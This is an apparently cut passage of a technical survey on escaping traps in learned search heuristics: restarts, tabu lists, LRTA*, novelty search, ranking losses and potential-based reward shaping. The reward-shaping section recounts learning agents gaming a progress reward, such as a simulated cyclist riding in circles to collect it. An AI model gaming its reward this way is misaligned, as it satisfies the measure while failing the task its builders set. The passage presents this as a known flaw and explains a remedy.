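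A heuristic with a high tau can still trap a search. Suppose training corrects the heuristic at A and B, to 4 and 5, but leaves C at 4. Tau rises to 0.8, and greedy best-first search wastes at most one expansion. But hill-climbing now stops at S without taking a step, because both of S's neighbours have higher values. Before the correction, it moved, though in the wrong direction. An agent that uses hill-climbing therefore needs the exit-distance test as well.

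The choice of states also affects the result. Wilt and Ruml found true distances by searching backwards from the goal through 10,000 states, then sampled a tenth of them. This takes little computation when a program can run actions in reverse, but it covers only states near the goal. The worst errors may be elsewhere, so the sample should also include states from the agent's failed searches wherever the builder can work out their true distances.

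### Local optima in learned value functions

*Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (Bagatella and Martius, 2023) examines traps in value functions learned by neural networks. Agents explored a simulated environment without a task and later had to reach goals chosen by the researchers. The agents had only the exploration data, a learned model of the environment and a value function V(s; g), which estimates how well an agent in state s can reach goal g. Higher values are better, so the traps are local maxima.

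A state is a "T-local optimum" if it has a higher value than every other state the agent can reach in one step, but a lower value than some state elsewhere. Its depth is k if the agent needs k + 1 steps to reach a state with a higher value. With the signs of the heuristic reversed, B is a T-local optimum of depth 4.

Bagatella and Martius proved that a perfect value function of this kind has no such optima. When each action has only one possible outcome, this is because the best action from a state d steps from the goal leads to a state d − 1 steps away, which has a higher value. Every T-local optimum in a learned value function is therefore a learning error. By contrast, h⁺ has traps in the robot-arm puzzle even when a program calculates it exactly.

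The experiments used a large maze, a robot in a kitchen, a pushing task and a room with buttons to press in order. For each environment, Bagatella and Martius collected 200,000 steps of exploration and trained 30 value functions on resampled data. They then recorded the paths of a planner that looked 15 steps ahead. They couldn't check every reachable state, so they compared each state on a path with the states the model predicted after random actions, and with random states from the data.

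In most of the environments, runs that avoided apparent local optima were more likely to succeed. The link was weaker in tasks that need only short plans, such as pushing. The estimates are noisy, partly because the test checks only a random sample of actions. If the sample misses the action that leads to a higher value, the test counts an ordinary state as a local optimum.

One way to escape a trap is to plan a few steps ahead. A network trained to pick the action with the best next value is equivalent to a planner with a horizon of 1, so any T-local optimum can trap it. A planner with a horizon of H picks the sequence of H actions that ends in the state with the highest value. It can escape if H is greater than the depth of the trap, so an agent at B needs a horizon of 5. The proof assumes a perfect model, a planner that always finds the best sequence, and an agent that can stay in place.

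For deeper traps, Bagatella and Martius replaced long-range value estimates with chains of short-range estimates, since short-range estimates tend to be more accurate. Their program samples states from the exploration data and links them in a graph, weighting each link by the learned value of getting from one state to the other. It removes the links with the lowest values, which represent long distances, but keeps enough to connect the agent to the goal. It then multiplies the values along a path. For example, if each step multiplies the value by 0.9, a three-step link has a value of 0.73, and two such links multiply to 0.53, the correct value for six steps.

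Planning alone improved success rates in most tasks but left long-range errors in the maze and the button task. Adding the graph raised success significantly in both. This fix requires more computation at every decision and does not correct the value function itself. The planner may also exploit errors in the learned model, which could mislead an agent that is no longer stuck, although Bagatella and Martius found this effect modest in their experiments.

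## Getting a stuck search moving again

A search stuck at B has stopped even though its score ranks G higher. The builder can keep the score and change how the agent moves, so that it starts again elsewhere, accepts worse states for a while, or searches outwards until it finds a better one. The builder can also let the agent correct the score as it goes. These repairs help only where a better score also means a better plan, which isn't the case for P and Q.

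### Restarts, random moves and tabu lists

Restarting is the easiest fix to add. On the six-state map, hill-climbing reaches G if it starts at C or D and gets stuck at B if it starts at S, A or B. With random starts among these five states, it would need 2.5 attempts on average. But random starts only suit problems where the answer is a state. In satisfiability, for example, the search can start from any assignment of true and false. A robot at S needs a route from S, and restarting there repeats the same moves unless the agent makes some of its choices at random.

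Moving purely at random requires no memory or score. The six states form a line, B–A–S–C–D–G. An agent that picks a random neighbour each time takes 25 moves on average to get from B to G, compared with 5 by the direct route.

Simulated annealing is more selective. It proposes a random neighbour, always accepts a better one, and accepts a worse one with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where Δ is how much worse the value gets and T is a "temperature" that the program lowers over time. The step from B to A makes the heuristic worse by 1. The agent accepts it 37% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 0.7% of the time at 0.2, so an agent that cools too early stays at B.

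Tabu search keeps a list of recently visited states, forbids moves to them, and takes the best neighbour that remains, even if it is worse than the current state. At B this leaves no legal move, because the only neighbour is A, where the agent has just been. If the agent may ignore the list when it has no other move, a list that holds only the last state is enough here. The agent steps back to A, can't return to B, and continues through S, C and D to G. Wider traps need longer lists, because the agent can walk in a circle that is longer than the list.

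None of these methods requires the heuristic to be admissible or consistent, so they work with learned scores too. But a tabu list requires the agent to recognise states it has already visited. If states are camera images or passages of text, two versions of the same situation will rarely match exactly, so the list has to forbid similar states as well. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, write that simulated annealing and tabu search can still fail when local optima are everywhere.

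### Searching outwards for an exit

FF uses enforced hill-climbing, which means it moves downhill and searches breadth-first for an exit when it gets stuck. From B, it looks at A, S, C and D before it finds G.

Coles and Smith (2007) describe two weaknesses of this method in *Marvin*. The outward searches are exhaustive and take up much of the planning time. The method can also fail, because it commits to each exit it finds and discards the alternatives. If the link from S to A were one-way, for example, the search from B would run out of states. When the method fails, FF restarts from the initial state with a best-first search, which restores the guarantee of finding a plan but throws away the earlier work.

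Their own planner, Marvin, replaces the breadth-first search with "least-bad-first" search, which expands the state with the best heuristic value first, even though every state in the trap is at least as bad as the one where the search got stuck. Coles and Smith compared the two methods with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. In a domain based on the dining philosophers, a puzzle about processes that compete for shared resources, least-bad-first search solved all 48 problems and breadth-first search solved 14. Every first step out of the trap led to a state with a worse heuristic value, but the next step led to a less bad one. Breadth-first search tried all the other first steps before it took that next step.

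The gain was smaller in a domain about moving oil through pipelines, where the method solved 34 problems instead of 30. The plans were also generally longer, because least-bad-first search doesn't always find the nearest exit. The method solved fewer full-sized problems in the card game FreeCell. It depends on the heuristic being informative inside the trap, where a builder has most reason to doubt it.

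Marvin can also store the sequence of actions that led out of a plateau as a single "macro-action" and try it on later plateaus. This halved the planning time in the philosophers domain, where the same sequence works repeatedly. In a warehouse domain, it raised the number of solved problems from 15 to 18. In a delivery domain, Marvin stored sequences of repeated walking or driving that fitted only certain distances, and these usually slowed it down.

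When a search is stuck on a plateau in a learned score, it will commit to fewer false exits if it accepts only improvements larger than the score's usual error. The same tolerance helps a builder find the plateaus.

### Raising the values of visited states

The methods above treat the heuristic as fixed. Learning Real-Time A*, or LRTA*, which Richard Korf introduced in 1990, corrects it during the search. It suits agents that must act before they can plan a whole route. Bulitko and Lee (2006), in *Learning in Real-Time Search*, give the rule for an agent that looks one step ahead. For each neighbour, the agent adds the cost of going there to the neighbour's heuristic value. It moves to the neighbour with the lowest sum, and if that sum is higher than the current state's own value, the sum becomes the new value:

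$$h(s) \leftarrow \max\Big(h(s),\ \min_{s'}\big[c(s,s') + h(s')\big]\Big)$$

Here c(s, s′) is the cost of moving from s to its neighbour s′. The table shows the agent's progress on the six-state map. When two sums are equal, the agent moves towards the side it has not yet explored.

| Move | State | Sums for the neighbours | Value of the state | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 3, C: 5 | stays at 3 | A |
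| 2 | A | S: 4, B: 2 | stays at 2 | B |
| 3 | B | A: 3 | rises from 1 to 3 | A |
| 4 | A | S: 4, B: 4 | rises from 2 to 4 | S |
| 5 | S | A: 5, C: 5 | rises from 3 to 5 | C |
| 6 | C | S: 6, D: 2 | stays at 4 | D |
| 7 | D | C: 5, G: 1 | stays at 1 | G |

B's value of 1 is too low if the only way out costs 1 and leads to a state with a value of 2. By correcting such errors, the agent raises the values in the trap until C looks no worse than A. It reaches the goal in 7 moves, while the shortest path takes 3. If it broke both kinds of tie the other way, it would go back into the branch several times and need 13 moves.

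Korf proved that LRTA* always reaches the goal if the state space is finite, the goal is reachable from every state and every action has a cost above zero. The proof does not depend on how accurate the heuristic is, so the guarantee also holds for learned heuristics. He also showed that if the heuristic is admissible, an agent that repeats the journey and keeps its corrections will eventually settle on an optimal path.

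The second guarantee can fail on this map if we add the direct road of length 4 from S to G. When the agent comes back to S from the dead-end branch, the sums are 5 through A, 5 through C and 4 by the road, so it takes the road then and on every later journey. C's value of 4 is too high, but the agent never visits C, and LRTA* could not lower the value even if it did. The agent therefore never finds the path of length 3. If no estimate is more than w times the true distance, the final path is at most w times as long as the shortest one. Here w is 2, because C's value is twice its true distance.

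An agent may have to travel a long way to fill in a trap. Bulitko and Lee tested agents on 1,000 route-finding problems using maps from the game *Baldur's Gate*, which the agents had to discover as they went. The researchers measured the total distance each agent travelled over repeated journeys until it stopped learning.

| Method | Delay before the first move | Total distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
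| A*, replanning at each obstacle | 3.09 ms | 159 |
| LRTA*, looking 1 step ahead | 0.05 ms | 9,346 |
| LRTA*, looking 9 steps ahead | 0.92 ms | 4,423 |

Multiplying the starting heuristic by 3.3 cut LRTA*'s total to 1,908, and the final routes were 2.2% longer than the shortest. This worked because the original heuristic ignored walls and was often too low, so larger values needed fewer corrections. A network usually overestimates some values and underestimates others, so multiplying its output would make the overestimates worse.

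Bulitko and Lee also tested an agent that steps back to the previous state after every correction, so that it can correct that state's score too and perhaps choose differently there. On small maps this cut the total distance from 935 to 457, but made the first journey almost twice as long. On the larger maps it didn't reduce the total.

LRTA* stores only the values it has changed, so a builder can leave the network unchanged and store corrections in a separate table. The table helps when the agent returns to exactly the same state, which happens often on a grid but rarely for a robot with a camera.

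### Steering away from depressions

Hernández and Baier developed two ways for an agent of this kind to leave a heuristic depression sooner. In "mark-and-avoid", the agent marks every state whose value has risen above its original value and prefers unmarked states whenever it can reach one. On the map, it marks B and then A, so it chooses S over B and later C over A. It reaches G in 7 moves no matter how it breaks ties.

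When every available state is marked, an agent using "move-to-border" chooses the state whose heuristic value has risen least, on the assumption that the heuristic's errors are smaller near the edge of a depression than deep inside it.

They added both methods to LSS-LRTA* and RTAA*, two relatives of LRTA* that correct many values at once, and tested them on 12 game maps and 4 mazes. Mark-and-avoid improved LSS-LRTA*'s routes by 4% to 25% on their measure of route quality, but hardly improved RTAA*'s. Move-to-border improved LSS-LRTA*'s routes by a factor of between 1.5 and about 10 by the same measure, with the largest gains when the agent had little time to look ahead. RTAA* with move-to-border did better than plain RTAA* in 71% of runs on the game maps and worse in 8%. In the mazes, it did better in 78% of runs and worse in 19%.

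Narrow corridors are the main danger, because an agent can mark the passage that leads to the goal and then explore everything else before it goes back. Hernández and Baier constructed a grid where this detour grows without limit as the grid gets wider. The gains apply to a single journey, but the agent generally needs more journeys to settle on the shortest route because it corrects fewer states.

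The proofs that the agent reaches the goal require a consistent heuristic, and the one on the map is inconsistent because the step from C to D lowers the value by 3 but costs only 1. As a result, the agent raises S's value and marks the state, although the original value of 3 was correct. With a learned heuristic, a mark may mean that the state's own value was too low or that a neighbour's was too high, so the agent should prefer unmarked states but still be able to return to marked ones.

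### Searching for novelty

All these methods use the score to decide where to go, but Lehman and Stanley tested a search that ignores it. They were studying deceptive objectives, which lead the search away from the solution. One of their examples is a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when a person pulls their fingers apart. The person has to push their fingers together first to get out, so a score that rewarded pulling them apart would penalize the necessary move.

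Their main test was a search for a neural network that could drive a simulated robot through mazes with dead ends near the goal. The network used six distance sensors and four sensors for the direction of the goal. Ordinary evolution varies a population of networks and keeps those whose robots finish nearest to the goal. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that this rule discards the intermediate solutions that a successful network would have to develop from. A robot that has made the first turns of the correct route may still be farther from the goal than one in a dead end.

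Novelty search keeps the networks whose robots do something new. The designer chooses a description of behaviour, such as the robot's final position, and a measure of distance between behaviours. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

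where μ_i is the i-th most similar behaviour. A behaviour enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.

On the six-state map, suppose that earlier robots have finished at S, A and B, and that k is 2. If the next robot finishes at A, its two nearest neighbours are at distances 0 and 1, so its novelty is 0.5. If it finishes at C, they are at distances 1 and 2, so its novelty is 1.5. Novelty search therefore ranks C above A, although C has the worst heuristic value on the map.

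Lehman and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to select networks for novelty and for progress toward a goal. Novelty search needed significantly fewer trials to find a network that reached the goal. In a second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, it produced controllers that made the robot walk significantly farther than controllers selected for distance did.

Searching for new behaviours is more efficient than trying every network, because many networks lead to the same final position. The algorithm also starts with small networks and gradually adds connections, so it tends to find simple behaviours before complex ones. The approach is harder to apply when the designer has no short description of behaviour. Two numbers describe a position on a floor, but it is much less obvious how to measure the distance between two proofs or two computer programs. Novelty also doesn't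 indicate success, so the agent needs a separate, reliable test of whether a candidate has reached the goal.

Researchers designed these mazes so that the distance to the goal would mislead the search, which makes them a favourable test. They are still in use, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls them a representative benchmark for the field. The results provide little evidence about problems where the score is usually right.

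### Greedy and branching search in AI research agents

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares simple hill-climbing with broader search on practical problems. It tests six agents that use a language model to improve machine-learning code. Each agent repeatedly proposes a change, runs the code and sees a validation score. The 18 tasks cover ten areas, including privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. Each agent attempted every task three times, for 324 attempts in total, and could run the validation command up to 100 times per attempt. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so that differences in the results would come from their search strategies.

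After each run, Zou and colleagues tested the version with the best validation score on separate test data. They report the improvement over the starting code as a fraction of the metric's full range, so raising accuracy from 60% to 70% counts as 0.1. They later built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch. The table shows the mean improvement for each of the seven agents, overall and separately for the nine tasks where improvements were dense and the nine where they were sparse.

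| Agent | How it searches | All tasks | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search in four stages, with a journal of past experiments | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Improves the best version in a tree, sometimes repairs a broken one | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
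| OpenEvolve | Evolves a varied population of programs, an approach AIRA2 also uses | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Tests a batch of ideas separately | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search with UCT | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

Autoresearch keeps a change only if the validation score strictly improves, and it stores only the current best version. It still almost matched the best tree search. It ranked first of seven where improvements were dense and sixth where they were sparse. A greedy agent wastes few steps when most small changes bring a gain, but when most of them fail, it still rejects any change that lowers the score, even if that change would lead to a gain later.

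AdaptiveSearch begins exactly like Autoresearch and records the best improvement so far. Once it has completed at least 51 steps, it checks how much this record has risen over the last 50. If the average rise is 0.0005 per step or less, which is 0.025 in total, the agent switches permanently to branching. The number of branches depends on how many steps remain:

- More than 30: three branches
- 16 to 30: two branches
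- 4 to 15: one branch
- 3 or fewer: no switch

The branches start from the best versions found so far, and the agent runs them in turn. Each branch is its own greedy search, but its first idea must use a different mechanism from the other branches, not just a few different settings. If a branch stalls close to the original code, the agent asks for deeper changes. If it stalls while trying many unrelated directions, the agent returns to the direction that worked most recently.

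The margins are too small to settle which strategy is best. AdaptiveSearch's average lead of 0.015 over AI Scientist v2 adds up to 0.27 across 18 tasks, which is less than the standard deviation of AI Scientist v2's three results on one continual-learning task (0.339). A fairer test would also use new tasks, because Zou and colleagues designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing how the other agents did on these ones, and the rule for detecting a branch that has stayed close to the original code uses a constant calculated from the earlier runs on the same task.

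The division into dense and sparse tasks was also made after the agents had run. It is based on how much the six agents improved for a given amount of change to the code, so a task counts as dense partly because the agents did well on it. One sparse task, which tests whether an image classifier can ignore misleading colours, accounts for about 60% of Autoresearch's deficit against AI Scientist v2 on the sparse tasks. Without it, Autoresearch would rank fourth of the original six on those tasks instead of fifth. The evidence that greedy search suits dense improvements is therefore weak, though the idea is plausible.

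Agents that tried more kinds of solution did not improve more. Zou and colleagues grouped the versions of the code by similarity and found a correlation of only 0.01 between the number of groups per valid step and final improvement. Agents that moved farther from the original code did slightly better (0.12), as did those that kept to fewer directions (0.14), but neither correlation was statistically significant within the dense or the sparse tasks alone. The result doesn't contradict Lehman and Stanley's, because none of these agents searched purely for novelty, but it is a reason to doubt that variety alone will free a stuck agent.

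Zou and colleagues removed the agents' own code editors and extra tools, such as literature search, so the original systems might perform better or rank differently. The 100-step limit may also affect the ranking. A builder who copies the switching rule should adjust its threshold to the task. Autoresearch gained only 0.035 on the average sparse task, so a rule that requires a gain of 0.025 every 50 steps would often end greedy search while it was still making progress.

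## Training a score that a search can follow

The repairs above leave the network unchanged. Retraining it may remove traps, so that the search doesn't have to escape them on every run. But a low average error in training doesn't show that the traps are gone, because a search visits different states from those in the training set.

DeepCubeA generates its training states by making random moves backwards from the solved puzzle. But a search expands states with low heuristic values first, so it tends to find the states whose values are too low. Suppose a network is right about 99.9% of a million states and underestimates the distance to the goal by 15 steps for the other thousand. Its mean squared error is only 0.225, but a greedy search that enters this region may expand all thousand states before any others.

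Hadar and colleagues found a state of this kind in a sliding-tile puzzle with 35 tiles. Most tiles were in place and the others were close to their positions, but the solution still needed many moves because tiles can only slide into the blank space. A network trained with DeepCubeA's method estimated the distance as 3.1 moves. Six networks trained on states from searches estimated it as between 14.6 and 16.3.

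### How single-step training leaves depressions

DeepCubeA's training target for a state s, other than the goal, is

$$h_{\text{target}}(s) = \min_{s'}\big[c(s,s') + h_{\theta^-}(s')\big]$$

These targets are the same sums as in LRTA*, except that they use an older copy of the network, θ⁻, so that they don't shift after every adjustment. The goal's target is 0. Training reduces the mean squared difference between the network's outputs and these targets.

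If a table stores the values and the program keeps updating every state, the values converge to the true costs. On the six-state map, three rounds of updates are enough. But if training never samples B, its value stays at 1, so A's stays at 2. C's value falls to 2 at the first update, and after that every sampled state matches its target, so the training error is zero. Yet A's value is 2 too low and B's is 4 too low.

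Training a neural network on one state also changes its output for similar states. This might correct B's value anyway, but it can also make the value worse.

### Learning from short searches

Hadar and colleagues' method, limited-horizon Bellman-based learning, changes both the training states and their targets:

1. Sample a state and search from it for a fixed number of expansions, using A*, greedy best-first search or another algorithm. The older copy of the network supplies the heuristic.
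2. Add an auxiliary node, z, and link every frontier state to it. A frontier state is one that the search has discovered but not expanded. The cost of its link is its heuristic value.
3. Reverse all the links and run Dijkstra's algorithm from z, which finds the shortest distance from z to every state.
4. Train the network to output these distances.

Each target is the cost of a known path to a frontier state plus the heuristic value at that state, using the frontier state with the lowest total. The target therefore often includes the cost of several known steps instead of one. Dijkstra's algorithm also handles loops in the map, which a simple backward calculation from the frontier would not.

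Suppose the program runs greedy best-first search from S with three expansions. It expands S, A and B, which leaves C on the frontier. C's link to z has weight 4, so the targets are 4 at C, 5 at S, 6 at A and 7 at B. If the network learns these targets exactly, a second search from S expands S, C and D and discovers G.

| State | Original value | After the first search | After the second search | True cost |
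|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for A and B are now 2 too high because their targets included C's error, but the next greedy search goes straight to G. The first search entered the trap, so the trap's states became training data.

Hadar and colleagues compared this method with single-step training on three puzzles. They also tested a variant that takes its states from searches but keeps the single-step targets. They trained both search-based versions with 10, 50 and 100 expansions per search, and tested every network on 200 problems per puzzle, with a limit of 10 minutes per problem. They used a weighted A* solver that can expand states in batches.

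- **35-tile puzzle:** The single-step network failed on one problem. Most of the search-trained networks solved all 200. With one state per batch, the single-step network also made the solver generate far more states.
- **Lights Out on a 7 × 7 grid:** The single-step network solved between 4.7% and 13.2% of the problems, depending on the batch size. All the search-trained networks did better.
- **Rubik's Cube:** With one state per batch, the single-step network solved 68.8%, and three of the six search-trained networks solved everything. The single-step network needed about a hundred times as many states as the variant with single-step targets.

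Choosing training states by search helped on all three puzzles, but the evidence for the longer targets is mixed. The longer targets usually did better than single-step targets on Lights Out and sped up learning on the sliding-tile puzzle. On the Rubik's Cube, the variant with single-step targets produced better final networks. The best number of expansions also varied, and trying several takes a long time because one training run took between 3 and 12 days.

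### Training for order instead of distance

Greedy best-first search uses only the order of the heuristic values, so doubling every value would not change which states it expands. A network can therefore learn to rank states instead of predicting their distance from the goal. In *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez trained one linear model each way, using the same features, for elevator-planning problems. The ranking model solved 34 of 35 problems and the distance model solved 15, even though the ranking model's typical error in distance was 419 steps and the distance model's was 3.8.

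In *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, Chrestien and colleagues give the exact condition under which a search expands no unnecessary states. As long as the search has expanded only states on one optimal path, its queue contains exactly one state from that path. The search stays on the path if that state ranks strictly ahead of everything else in the queue at every step. If another state ever ties with it or ranks ahead of it, the search may expand a state it didn't need.

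On the six-state map, the condition for greedy best-first search comes to three inequalities, because A stays in the queue throughout:

$$h(C) < h(A), \qquad h(D) < h(A), \qquad h(G) < h(A)$$

The original heuristic fails only the first comparison, because it assigns 4 to C and 2 to A. The values at S and B don't matter. For A*, the same comparisons use f = g + h.

Counting broken inequalities doesn't give a network a smooth quantity to reduce, so Chrestien and colleagues use a ranking loss instead. For greedy search it is

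$$L = \sum_{(i,j)} \log\big(1 + e^{\,h(s_i) - h(s_j)}\big)$$

where s_i is the state on the path and s_j is a state off the path that is in the queue at the same time. The broken inequality contributes 2.13 to the loss on the map, and the other two contribute 0.31 and 0.13. Training therefore mostly lowers C and raises A.

Training for distance often uses only the states on solved paths. A network could be exactly right at S, C, D and G, and so have zero training error, but give A a value of 1. Greedy search would then go to A first. A builder could add A to the training set, but would have to work out its true distance. With the ranking loss, the builder only needs to know that A is off the path.

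Chrestien and colleagues tested the two kinds of training on eight types of problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. For types with several sizes, it shows the results for the largest. Each ranking loss matches the search that used it.

| Problem | A*, trained for distance | A*, trained for order | Greedy, trained for distance | Greedy, trained for order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
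| Blocksworld | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry | 92 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| N-puzzle | 83 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Spanner | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Elevators | 36 | 91 | 76 | 85 |
| Sokoban, 7 boxes | 42 | 55 | 43 | 49 |
| Maze with teleports, 60 × 60 | 32 | 49 | 34 | 48 |
| Sliding tiles, 7 × 7 | 32 | 39 | 32 | 36 |

The paper describes ranking as always better, but with greedy search it only matched distance training on four of the eight problems. The gain on Elevators with greedy search is also uncertain, because the ranking result had a standard deviation of 11 points across three runs. The evidence is stronger for A*, which expanded an average of 33 states on Elevators with the ranking loss and 657 with distance training. The difference was smaller on the largest Sokoban problems, with 643 states for ranking and 755 for distance training.

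Some of the gain came from extra data, because the ranking losses used states one step off the path and distance training did not. A simpler loss that ranked only consecutive states on the path solved 75% of the Elevators problems with A*, but only 35% of the largest mazes. Garrett and colleagues had found that adding neighbouring states made their linear models slightly worse, so a builder should test whether the extra states help.

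Chen and Thiébaux (2024), in *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning*, repeated the comparison on 720 problems from eight domains that involve quantities such as capacities. Ranking solved more problems than distance training, 445 against 379 with linear models and 326 against 319 with neural networks. But the whole gain with linear models came from one domain, Childsnack, where the count rose from 22 to 90. On the other seven domains together, distance training solved 357 and ranking solved 355.

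Chen and Thiébaux's ranking method also fixes a flaw in earlier ones, which treated every neighbour off the training path as worse, even if it was equally close to the goal. Their method only requires that such a neighbour not get a better value. It also requires the value to fall by at least the cost of the action at each step along the path. Without this second rule, hill-climbing can get stuck. For example, values of 10 at S and A and 9 at C, D and G satisfy all three inequalities above, but hill-climbing would stop at C because D is no better.

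Recent work still uses ranking. *Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning* (2025) trains a linear model on pairs of states and gives each pair its own margin and importance. *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025) uses a learned value function only to order states. Its planner alternates between a queue in that order and one ordered by a conventional heuristic, so a trap in the learned score can take up only about half of the expansions.

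A score trained to rank states doesn't estimate their distance to the goal, so a builder can't use it to bound the cost of A*'s path, and a value of 0 doesn't identify the goal. Dead ends also remain a problem. In a delivery domain with many of them, Garrett and colleagues' models ranked states almost perfectly on the training plans but solved between one and three of ten problems, while the original FF heuristic solved four. The training states all came from successful plans, so they included no dead ends. Garrett and colleagues suggest training a separate dead-end detector.

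### Rewards for progress

Value functions usually come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, an untrained agent may almost never receive it. Builders therefore add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

These rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

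*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small example in which every move subtracts 1 from the reward and a move towards the goal also adds 3. A step forward then nets 2 and a step back nets −1, for a total gain of 1. An agent that repeats the two steps forever therefore collects more than the 100 it would get at the goal.

The remedy is to charge for steps away. The builder gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

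$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies future rewards for each step of delay. When γ = 1, the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero:

$$[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_n)] = 0$$

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the potentials cancel. If the potential rises by 3 with each step forward in Klassen's example, a step back subtracts 3 from the reward. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

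Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The theorem has these conditions:

- The problem has finitely many states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next.
- Φ depends only on the state, and F uses the same γ as the agent.
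- If γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state that the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing more. This state has a potential of 0.

The reason is clearest for an episode that starts at s₀ and ends in a final state with a potential of 0. The discounted extra rewards cancel as they do in the loop, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀). Every route from s₀ gets this same addition, so the best route stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the problem.

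The potential doesn't have to be accurate. On the six-state map, suppose each move costs 1 and Φ is the faulty heuristic with its sign flipped. The direct route from S to G earns −3 for its moves and +3 in extra rewards, for a total of 0. The detour through A and B earns −7 and the same +3, for a total of −4, so the direct route is still better by 4.

But a bad potential can slow learning. On this map, the agent gets 0 for moving from S to A and −2 for moving from S to C, so it has to explore further before it learns that C is better. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential for the agent's initial value estimates. A bad potential therefore acts like bad initial estimates, which training has to correct.

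A builder who plans to search with the learned value function also needs to add Φ(s) back to each state's value. Shaping lowers the true value of each state by Φ(s), so even a perfectly trained value function can rank states in the wrong order for search. With the faulty potential above, the shaped values are 0 at S, −2 at A, 2 at C and 0 at D and G. Hill-climbing toward higher values would move from S to C and stop there. Adding Φ(s) back gives −3 at S, −4 at A, −2 at C, −1 at D and 0 at G, and the agent can climb to the goal.

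### Where the guarantee fails

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that when a problem has several final states, each must have a potential of 0. Suppose an agent can choose between a goal worth 100 with a potential of 10 and a goal worth nothing with a potential of 1,000. With γ = 1 and a starting potential of 0, the total rewards are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to choose the worthless goal.

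A learned potential may also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a proof that the guarantee still holds when this happens, while *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard proof doesn't cover one that changes. The rewards still cancel if the program subtracts the same number it added when the agent entered the state, but they may not if it recalculates that number with an updated network.

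Language models now also write reward functions, which often lack the required form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer runs or make the agent put off finishing. Giving the bonus only once for each milestone stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which run is best.

Some builders break the conditions on purpose. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, train language-model agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged database. After each turn, a program compares the agent's files with the correct intermediate results and calculates a potential between 0 and 1. The total reward for an attempt is

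$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{passes}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent submits a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and s_T is the final state of its files. An agent can't profit from undoing and redoing its work, because only the final state counts. But it keeps the reward for partial progress, which Ng and colleagues' theorem would take away at the end.

Hu and colleagues keep this reward because their training algorithm compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same task. If all of them fail and score 0, the algorithm learns nothing. With eight attempts and a 5% chance of success on each, all eight fail 66% of the time. Standard shaping wouldn't help, because its rewards would cancel out over each attempt and every failed attempt would still score 0.

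Their 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of a set of computing and mathematics tasks at least once in five tries, a 65% improvement over the model they started from. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the progress reward, because the training tasks were also new.

Under this formula, a successful attempt always earns more than a failed one, but a policy that sometimes succeeds can earn less on average than one that never does. Suppose one policy solves a task 10% of the time and makes no progress otherwise, while another always gets 80% of the way and never finishes. Their average rewards are 0.125 and 0.2, so training favours the second. If the weight on progress were 0.1 instead of 0.25, the averages would be 0.11 and 0.08, and training would favour the first.

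## Checking whether deeper search helps

Even a well-trained score contains errors, and the usual remedy is to look further ahead before relying on it. Chess programs improved this way for decades. But around 1980 the computer scientists Beal, Nau and Pearl analysed games in which looking further ahead leads to worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology.

### How errors build up

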